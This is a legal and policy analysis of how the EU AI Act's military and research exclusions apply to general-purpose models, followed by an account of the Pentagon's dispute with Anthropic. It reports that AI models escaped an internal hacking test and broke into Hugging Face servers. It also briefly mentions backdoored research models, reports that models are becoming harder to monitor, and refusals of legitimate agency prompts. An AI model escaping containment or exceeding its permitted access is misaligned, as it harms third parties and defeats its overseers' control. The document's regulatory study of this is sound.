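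This gives a ministry that wants to avoid the Act a reason to buy the ordinary model and hire someone else to change it, or change it itself. Neither route depends on whether Article 2(3) covers models, so the gap would remain even if the Court adopted the strict reading.

### A model trained only for a defence ministry

Some military models need no exemption from the duties on general-purpose models. For example, a model trained only to classify sonar echoes is not general-purpose, however much computing its training took. The difficult case is a large language model that a ministry wants to use for everything from translation to operational planning.

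If the ministry trains the model with its own staff and keeps it, the Act probably does not apply. The Act's duties for models apply only when a model is placed on the market, which means supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and the ministry has not supplied the model to anyone. The Act also applies to putting into service, which includes an organisation's own use, but this covers only systems. A public authority can be a model provider, as the law firm Weil notes, quoting the Act's definition, but only if it places the model on the market.

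The guidelines on general-purpose models complicate this a little, because they count some internal uses as placing on the market, including those that affect people's rights. A ministry that used its own model to vet recruits might fit that description. But the argument for applying the powers clause is strongest here, at least where the model serves national security, because the EU would have no commercial supplier to regulate and the Office would have to deal with the ministry itself.

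A contractor that trains the model and sells it to the ministry is in a weaker position. A paid contract is a commercial activity, and the definition doesn't require more than one customer. The contractor could reply that a model only one ministry can buy was never on the *market* in any ordinary sense. It could add that every document it produced would be about secret state work, where the literal reading has its oddest results.

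Both sides have a reasonable case, but exemption seems somewhat more likely than not, more because a court would hesitate to make a ministry's supplier publish what the ministry wants to keep secret than because of the wording. The contractor's claim to exemption would weaken as soon as it offered the same model to an airline. The claim might also weaken if the ministry lent its system to the police. The Act would clearly cover the police's use of the system, but whether it covered the contractor's model would remain as uncertain as before.

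### Military systems that enter civilian use

The lending case has divided digital-rights groups and people who work with the defence industry. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, interviewed both sides. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, agreed with the Commission that even brief civilian use triggers the Act. Gambula denied that military AI is ungoverned before then, citing the procurement, certification and operational standards that suppliers have to meet in practice.

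Aljosa Ajanovic of European Digital Rights (EDRi) thought that a check at the point of civilian use comes too late for regulators to fully examine how the developers collected the data, trained the model or chose their assumptions. Ajanovic also argued that military systems treat people as potential threats by design, whoever the customer is. Surveillance tools built to find terrorists have later been used to monitor street protests.

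Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, argued that a military system could fail civilian standards because it may have learned from classified or unrepresentative data, or from data about people who never agreed to its use. Slijper also doubted that one round of military certification can establish much about a system that keeps changing.

The Act deals with Ajanovic's point more strictly than it seems to. Constantino and van der Linden think a repurposed military system would probably be high-risk if, for example, military police used it in a prison or during a riot. It would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements and carry a CE marking, the label that shows conformity with EU product rules. If nobody could show where the training data came from, the system should fail the assessment, and the police should not use it. Late assessment is therefore a problem for the police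 force that wants the system as well as for the regulator.

That answer depends on enforcement, and Constantino and van der Linden ask what guarantees it. Some of the rules also do not apply yet. According to Modulos, the duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment have been postponed until 2 December 2027, and policing is on the same list. Until then, a police force that takes over a military system must comply with data-protection law and the Act's bans, but not with the requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight that matter most to Ajanovic and Slijper.

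Gambula is right that defence buyers set their own rules, but a defence ministry tests mainly for what it needs. It may test thoroughly whether a system finds vehicles under camouflage without checking whether it misidentifies some ethnic groups in a crowded station. Military certification could therefore replace part of the civilian assessment, but hardly all of it.

Besliu's examples come from the European Defence Fund, through which the EU pays for defence research. FaRADAI, an €18 million project whose participants include the German company Hensoldt, develops AI that can adapt to military settings where data is scarce. EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project led by Spain's Indra, automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Both companies also develop dual-use AI. Indra aims its IndraMind product at both defence operations and civil infrastructure. Hensoldt makes mission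 computers that can connect military sensors to civilian aircraft electronics.

None of this proves that a system from either project has been put to civilian use. Hensoldt told Besliu that nobody had deployed its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. But neither company explained what would stop data, tools or know-how from moving between its military and civilian work, and no EU institution has the authority to follow a funded system after its project ends. A Commission spokesperson described the Fund as a research and development instrument that "does not go further than that". The Commission therefore has no routine way of learning whether a border force has started using a military system it helped pay for.

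With general-purpose models, know-how matters more than finished products. A company that learned from a defence project how to train a model on scarce data could use that method in a commercial model the next year. The Act would cover the commercial model like any other, but it does not treat a training method as a repurposed system, and it's hard to see how it could.

### How civilian rules reach defence buyers

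Cheverton argues that armies should not expect the exclusion to insulate them, calling exemptions "porous" because armies and civilians increasingly use the same technology. Cheverton spent fifteen years at the British defence ministry, and PrimerAI, which sells AI to defence customers, sponsored the paper, so the paper favours the buyers' point of view.

On this account, civilian rules can affect armies by shaping which products companies develop and what data and skilled staff are available. Courts may interpret the rules in ways that restrict domestic counter-terrorism or create legal liability outside combat. The rules also raise costs, which suppliers pass on to customers, and sometimes create security risks. For instance, a register of commercial models could help an enemy work out what a military tool is built on, even if the tool itself is not listed.

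Rules on general-purpose models could change what defence users are able to buy, even when the Act exempts everything those users do with the models. The French-language *First Analysis of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) likewise warns that the Act may still affect defence despite excluding it. If a provider trains its public model to refuse questions about explosives to meet its systemic-risk duties, an army that buys the same model gets the refusals too, unless it pays for a different version.

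The effect can benefit armed forces. An army that buys a regulated model gets one that its provider has tested, secured against theft and documented the limits of, with the cost spread over all the civilian customers. Cheverton partly agrees and recommends that defence organisations adopt civilian safety tools and align their technical standards with civilian ones where they can.

The paper describes more possibilities than actual cases. Its European example of a company holding back a product is Apple, which delayed AI features for EU users and attributed the delay to the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Consumer phone features are also poor evidence about military supply. A defence ministry can negotiate for a product that the public cannot get, and a large customer with its own budget is less dependent on what is sold to civilians than the argument implies. Smaller European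 armies that buy standard products are more dependent on it.

If the AI Office ordered a provider to withdraw a model, how much the military exclusion protected a ministry would depend on how the ministry accessed the model. A ministry that held the weights could probably keep running the model, because the Act does not cover its military use. One that rented access through the provider's ordinary European service could lose the model when other customers did, unless its government persuaded the Office to make an exception or the provider to keep a separate service running.

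## 2025–2026: Where the EU's research exclusion ends

A company with no military sales may still be exempt from parts of the AI Act because it is doing research. Unlike the military exclusion, the research clauses explicitly cover AI models, so they can lift the duties on general-purpose models. The limits of these clauses became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. The model with the largest known role was one that OpenAI had kept in-house.

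### Three clauses on research

Article 2(6), the science exclusion, exempts any system or model built and used only for scientific research. It has no time limit, so a model that qualifies could run for years without coming under the Act.

Article 2(8), the pre-release exclusion, exempts research, testing and development from the AI Act until the AI system or model is released or first used, but it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The exempt work can be wholly commercial, since Recital 25 (reproduced in the AI Act Explorer) extends the exclusion to "product-oriented research".

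The definition of a GPAI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research before release, so the duties for GPAI models don't apply to them. Recital 97 describes this exclusion more narrowly, as covering models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research. Under that wording, an unreleased model that was also used to answer the company's customer emails would fall within the definition.

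The Future of Life Institute's comparison of the old and new texts shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change Articles 2(6) and 2(8). Official explanations give little detail. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives research, development and prototyping before release as an example of exempt work but does not discuss the difficult cases. The Commission has promised guidance on the research exclusions but does not seem to have published it by early December 2026.

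The fullest analysis so far is *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI. It sets out the arguments for and against applying the Act to models that a company uses only internally.

### What counts as scientific

"Specifically" and "sole" are the easier words to interpret in the science exclusion. Pistillo takes them to mean that the developer must have built the model for science and must use it only for that. A commercial chatbot that a biologist uses to plan experiments does not qualify because its developer did not build it solely for science, and Recital 25 confirms that such systems stay under the Act. A model built for a physics project would lose the exclusion if the company's lawyers started using it to draft contracts.

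Recital 109 makes this slightly less clear by excusing people who develop *or* use models for scientific research. Read literally, it would exempt anyone who used an ordinary commercial model for science. Pistillo rejects that reading because, under the Court of Justice's case law, a recital cannot override the article it explains.

Pistillo leaves open what happens when a system is built only for scientific research but the model inside it is not. Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary company from earlier examples, puts its ordinary commercial model inside a system that only studies proteins. Article 2(6) mentions "AI systems or AI models", so the system might be exempt even though the model isn't. That seems the natural result, since the Act regulates systems and models separately. Tamarack would still have its duties for the model.

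The Act does not define "scientific", although Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented". Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. In REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research means developing a product or further developing a substance, and can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

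Some AI research passes both tests easily. Researchers train "model organisms", which are models with a deliberate fault such as a hidden backdoor, to see whether safety training removes the fault. Others train small, simplified models to work out how a model's internal calculations produce an answer. Pistillo also mentions a Google DeepMind model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. Pistillo places work on making AI chips run more efficiently on the product side, along with training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems.

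The test of scale works poorly for big science. The paper announcing the Higgs boson's discovery at the Large Hadron Collider had around 3,000 authors, and nobody would call it product development. The EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, has no test of scale and takes a broad view of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. Pistillo credits the comparison with the GDPR to another legal scholar, Finck. If the Court of Justice adopted the GDPR's broad view, much more company research would qualify for the exclusion.

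REACH still looks like the closer match on the question of purpose, because the AI Act, like REACH, separates scientific from product-oriented research. Article 2(6) doesn't require the research to take place at a university, so a company can qualify if it builds a model purely to study deception. But purpose is hard to determine when the research is about AI itself. Work on a research model might reveal a better training method, which the company might then use for its next chatbot. It would be harsh to decide afterwards that the original work had never been science. A company that builds a model specifically to improve its next chatbot has a much weaker claim to the exclusion.

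### When a company uses its own model

Few frontier companies can rely on the science exclusion for their main internal models. Whether the AI Act covers those models therefore depends more on the pre-release exclusion, and on whether a company ends that exclusion by using the model itself. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and a company can keep a model in-house permanently. Unlike California's SB 53, the AI Act does not use the term "internal use".

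The best argument for exemption is that the Act treats models differently from systems. Under Article 2(1), it applies to providers who place AI systems on the market *or put them into service*, but only to those who place general-purpose models on the market, which ordinarily means supplying them to somebody else. If legislators had wanted to cover a model that a company merely starts using, they could have written "put into service" for models too. Article 3(63) also supports this reading. Pistillo concedes that, on the surface, these texts "seem to leave no doubt".

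The best argument for coverage goes through Recital 97 and has three steps:

1. A model on its own is of little use to a company's staff. They need an interface, tools and access to the company's files, and a model with all of these is an AI system.
2. Under Article 3(11), a provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system for "own use in the Union".
3. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be considered to have placed the *model* on the market.

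If all three steps hold, an internal coding assistant can bring its underlying model under the Act even if it has no customers. The pre-release exclusion would not apply, because it ends when the system goes into service. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would perversely cover an internal tool built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the company's most capable model.

Pistillo also tries a more direct argument, based on a broad reading of "placing on the market". The definition covers supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", which the Commission interprets in its general guide to EU product rules as a business-related context, not necessarily a sale. An engineer's use of a model at work is certainly business-related. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also support the broad reading, since they count some internal processes as placing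 on the market. But Pistillo admits that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between the market and a company's own premises.

The argument from Recital 97 is better, but the same recital exempts a provider's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. A company could argue that its coding assistant qualifies. However, an assistant that writes a chatbot's code may be essential to the chatbot. The Commission's 2024 Q&A also limited this exemption to models without systemic risk, which rules out most frontier models.

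The words "in the Union" are the other weak point. If everyone who uses the model works in California, it is hard to call that the company's own use in the EU. Pistillo argues that the Act could still apply in some cases. Staff who use the system in a European office could count as "deployers" located in the EU, and the Act can apply to a foreign system if people in the EU use its output, such as research results sent to colleagues. But a company that kept an internal model and all its output away from its European offices would have a decent claim to be outside the Act, even if the model were dangerous.

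Andrš (2026) reached a similar practical conclusion in September, arguing in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. Andrš connects the issue to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build new versions of themselves without human help. This work would mostly happen inside a company, with models the public might never see. Andrš warns that internal models may be covered, which is easier to defend than a claim that they always are.

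For Tamarack, the likely results are these:

| What Tamarack does with an unreleased model | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Tests it before anyone uses it for work | Exempt under Article 2(8), unless duties reach back from a later release |
| Builds a small model that lies, only to study lying | Exempt under Article 2(6) |
| Lets engineers in Dublin use it to write code for a chatbot on sale | Probably covered |
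| Lets engineers in California, and nobody else, use it to design its successor | Unclear |
| Sells the successor and keeps the old model in-house | Successor covered; old model no more covered than before |

In the last row, selling the successor doesn't put the old model on the market, because customers receive a different model. But the sale makes it very hard to argue that the old model was used only for science, since its output went into a product.

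### Duties that reach back into training

The AI Act can also affect development through duties that come with a later release. Pistillo warns against confusing this with the question of internal use. A company that sells a model could have duties about how it trained that model, even if no employee had used it for work.

These duties come from Article 55, which includes development in the risk assessment for models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can voluntarily sign to show how they comply, is more detailed. Signatories commit to assessing systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and to continuing development of a model only if they find the risks acceptable.

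It is unclear how this fits with Article 2(8), under which the Act does not apply to development before release. One solution is that Tamarack has no obligations while it trains the model, but must be able to show on the day of release that it assessed the risks during training. A company can't go back and test a half-trained model a year later, so it would have to do this work at the time, even though nobody could yet require it.

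The other solution is that the duties apply during training to any model the company plans to release. The deadline for notifying the Commission supports this, because it can fall before training ends and would make little sense if the Act covered models only once they were released. But a company could easily postpone these duties by deciding late whether to release the model.

Either way, the duties apply to a model that Tamarack eventually sells but not to one it never sells, unless internal use is enough to trigger them. The Commission treats a provider's further training of a released model as part of that model's lifecycle, so an experimental version of a public model could inherit its duties, while a model that Tamarack trained from scratch would not.

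The Code also gives the AI Office an indirect way to learn about internal models. In the report on a released model, signatories describe how they use it to develop other models and outline how they will use other AI models to improve it over the next six months. A company with a powerful in-house research model may therefore have to mention it when reporting on a different model. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

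### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in began during an internal test of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI's later technical report, which Andrš quotes, attributed "the broadest confirmed role" to an "internal-only research model". The break-in was the first serious test of the Act's research clauses, less than a year after the duties for general-purpose models took effect.

The science exclusion probably does not cover that model. Calling it a research model does little to show otherwise, because at an AI company "research" often means work on the next product. OpenAI would have to show that it built the model for science alone and used it for nothing else. Under the standard that Pistillo borrows from chemicals law, it would also have to show that it used controlled conditions. OpenAI tried to isolate the test, so it could argue that it had controls and they failed, but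 the scale of the failure would make that argument difficult.

The pre-release exclusion gives OpenAI a better defence. Evaluating a model's hacking skills is plainly "testing", and if nobody at the company had yet used the model for ordinary work, the evaluation came before any release or first use. But if engineers in Europe already relied on the model, then on Pistillo's reading OpenAI had put a system containing it into service and the exclusion had ended. The phrase "internal-only" fits both situations, so whether the exclusion covered the model may depend on facts that only OpenAI has.

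The exception for real-world testing is of limited help to a regulator. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, such as trying out a recruitment tool on real applicants. OpenAI had planned a closed test, and the models reached real servers by accident. A clause about planned trials fits such an escape poorly, though one could argue that the conditions became real when the models reached those servers.

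Even if the evaluation was exempt from the AI Act, other EU laws, such as those on computer crime or personal data, could apply to the damage.

Even if a research model is exempt, OpenAI still has duties for the models it sells, which matters for incident reporting. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), a legal commentary, concludes that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and informed the AI Office.

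The Act's duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, so some future attacks could escape it. If a released model is involved in an attack, its provider has something to report. If the only model involved is one that a company trained from scratch, never sold and had not yet used for work, there may be no provider in the Act's sense and no duty to report. If two companies' tests led to equally damaging attacks, only a company that had included a commercial model in its test would have to report.

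The timing made enforcement harder. The AI Office's enforcement powers began only days after the break-in, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The New York Times described the incident as falling in a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before release, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

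The EU insists that the Act is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks or face large fines and even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

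These questions do not show that the Commission considers internal models covered, because both companies also sell models in Europe, and an escape during testing is relevant to how well they manage the risks of those models. The Commission can therefore learn a lot without taking a position on the research clauses. It would have to take one if it fined a company over an unreleased model.

### Universities and hospitals

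Academic lawyers mostly have the opposite complaint, that the exclusions protect too little. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that the Act's obligations apply in many more cases than AI researchers realise, and that researchers could face serious legal liability as a result. Kostov (2026) finds it odd that, although the Act is one of the few laws to exclude scientific research completely, the words "sole purpose" may make the exclusion too narrow to protect scientific freedom.

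Academic research rarely has a single purpose. In *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (npj Digital Medicine), Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis describe research and commercialisation as a spectrum that the Act treats as two separate categories. Public funders often require scientists to share their results with industry, and some will not fund a project unless a company takes part. Meeting a grant's conditions can therefore weaken a researcher's claim that the project served only science.

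The wording of Recital 25 suggests that a model that began as pure research does not lose its exemption retroactively when somebody finds a commercial use for it. The Act's duties apply when a system reaches the market or goes into service "as a result of" research, so a university that builds a tumour-detection tool for a study has not broken the law if a hospital adopts the tool two years later. But somebody then has to make the tool comply. If it is high-risk, that means documenting the training data and testing, and a team that kept poor records may have to start the work again.

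Publishing a model is another uncertain case. It is common because scientists are expected to let others check their work. Pistillo cites Hacker and colleagues' argument that a public release probably ends the science exclusion, since anyone can then use the model for any purpose. A university could answer that it never placed the model on the market because its activity was not commercial, but the Commission's guide to product rules does not automatically exempt universities on that ground. Whether a non-profit body counts as commercial depends on the circumstances, including how regularly it supplies such products and what it intends.

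Little of this concerns frontier models directly, because few universities could afford to train one. The academic cases mostly concern the rules for high-risk systems, such as medical tools, rather than the duties for models. They matter to the frontier debate because universities and OpenAI rely on the same two paragraphs. If the Court of Justice interpreted "scientific" broadly to protect a cancer laboratory, a frontier company would cite the judgment to claim the same exclusion.

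### Research freedom and risk before release

In Recital 25, the legislators justify the exclusions by saying that the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. Most experiments fail, and a researcher who had to write a risk assessment for each one would run fewer of them. The EU treaties also commit the Union to strengthening its scientific base. Safety research has a particular claim to an exclusion, because a rule that lets developers continue only if a model's risks are acceptable fits poorly when the model has been deliberately trained to deceive.

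This argument is convincing for small models. A deceptive model the size of GPT-2 will not break into servers, and making a doctoral student consult a lawyer about it benefits nobody.

The case for the research exclusion is much weaker for the largest models, because it depends on a model being harmless until the public can use it. The Hugging Face break-in disproved that. The models a company keeps for itself are often its most capable, and companies have growing reasons to use them. Anthropic has reported shifting an increasing share of its development work to AI, and in 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. A mistake by a model that helps to train its successors could spread to products long before anyone outside the company could examine it.

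The existing duties already cover most of these models because the companies intend to sell something eventually, as defenders of the exclusion can point out. But those duties mainly produce documents that the AI Office sees later, while an escape during testing causes harm immediately.

It seems more sensible to base the exemption on a model's scale than on its purpose. The EU could exempt all research below the systemic-risk threshold, regardless of who does it or why, and apply the duties on risk assessment, security and incident reporting to every model above it from the start of training. Neither the EU's research exemption nor China's has such an upper limit. One objection is that very large projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, can be pure science. But CERN had physicists review the collider's safety before switching it on, and few people thought this violated their academic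 freedom.

Finding unreleased models would be harder than defining where the research exclusion ends. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, researchers, members of the European Parliament and campaign groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties already depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power. Customers can notice problems with a product on sale, but the AI Office might have only the developer's word that an unreleased model exists.

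## 2025–2026: Government versions of commercial models and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Tamarack is imaginary, but frontier companies do adapt their models for military and intelligence use. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all had agreements with the Pentagon. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over two limits on the military's use of Claude, neither of which came from an AI law.

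### How the companies came to supply the Pentagon

OpenAI removed a blanket ban on military use from its usage policy in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Over the same period, the companies began offering government versions of their commercial products.

| Company | Government version | Main Pentagon agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Gov, January 2025 | June 2025, up to $200 million |
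| Anthropic | Claude Gov, in use from March 2025 | July 2025, up to $200 million over two years |
| xAI | Grok for Government, July 2025 | July 2025, up to $200 million |
| Google | Gemini for Government, August 2025 | July 2025, up to $200 million |

These sums are ceilings, so they don't show how much the Pentagon spent. They also leave out sales through other firms. The Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and defence contractors built Claude into their own products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

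The public can see little of this. The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with the four companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes those dealings as intimate. SB 53 does not require developers to publish their government contracts.

### How Claude Gov differs from Claude

A "government version" of a commercial model can be the same model hosted elsewhere. ChatGPT Gov, for example, mainly let agencies run OpenAI's models in their own cloud accounts. Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced in June 2025, is a separate set of models. Anthropic said at the time that they refused less often when handling classified material, were better at reading intelligence documents, and had been through the same safety testing as its other models.

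The lawsuit later revealed more about how Claude Gov's safeguards differ from those of commercial Claude. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training that makes the model follow human values and intentions, monitoring that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful use, and a usage policy that customers accept. Claude Gov's monitoring is weaker. It gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

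The third layer is also looser. By January 2026, the policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court called this policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

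Agencies want a special version because the commercial one can refuse their prompts. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud companies test its security and evaluate it independently. Testers give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these evaluations. They seem designed to establish whether the model is secure and does the customer's work well, rather than whether it could contribute to a catastrophe.

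It is unclear whether any SB 53 transparency report or published system card (the safety report a developer issues with a model) covers Claude Gov. The first versions came out before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and a later one may not be modified enough to need its own report. A system card for commercial Claude would be a poor substitute because the two products differ in what they refuse and how Anthropic monitors them, which matters a good deal in judging the risk.

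### Two limits and a deadline

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for generative AI. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts.

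Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reports that Amodei rejected the phrase "all lawful uses" because US law permits domestic surveillance of this kind. He also did not think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

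The Pentagon argued that the law already sets the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a December meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Officials would find that hard to accept in the middle of an operation.

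Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

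Thayer (2026) made a milder case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier of critical technology leaves commanders uncertain about what they can rely on if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

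On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply essential goods. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

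Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon.

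Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two different laws, but negotiations continued. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in both San Francisco and Washington, because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under one of the two laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

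On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The judges considered the risk of financial harm to one company "relatively contained" and did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to the reasoning quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lin issued a final ruling on 27 August. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update.

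Lin was not persuaded. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under these restrictions for two years and had given it a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company due process. Lin also found that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

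A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the wider wording of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that the Act covers what a supplier does to a product regardless of its motives, and accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble. It reasoned that although Anthropic had no remote switch, the company trained each new version of Claude, shaping what it would do, and the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using an old version forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

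Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Act lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", which suggested to her that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. She wrote that the Act did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

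| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
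| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Lawful under due process; any breach of the Act was harmless |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The rulings are compatible on the meaning of the two laws. Bot Mutiny notes that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin stressed the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts and the memorandum's complaints about Anthropic's statements to the press. The D.C. Circuit majority stressed that the Pentagon had demanded a contract term and acted when Anthropic refused it. There is evidence for both explanations, and the email of 4 March can support either. It suggests that officials did not really fear sabotage, but also that a signature might have ended the dispute.

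The Pentagon's strongest argument is about new versions, because a customer depends on its supplier's training choices even when the supplier is honest. But customers of every frontier AI company depend on it in this way, and the Pentagon can test each new version before using it. If this dependence is enough to justify designation, any AI supplier could probably be designated after a disagreement over terms.

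Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It claimed that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former US officials from both parties backed the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

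The request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands and the other designation remains struck down.

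### Classified work moves to other suppliers

Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic by 10 September and would move the rest by the end of the month, Michael said that day, according to Constantin. Palantir's work on Maven, a military AI programme, had switched months earlier. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials also described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. Vincent (2026) also reports, in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August.

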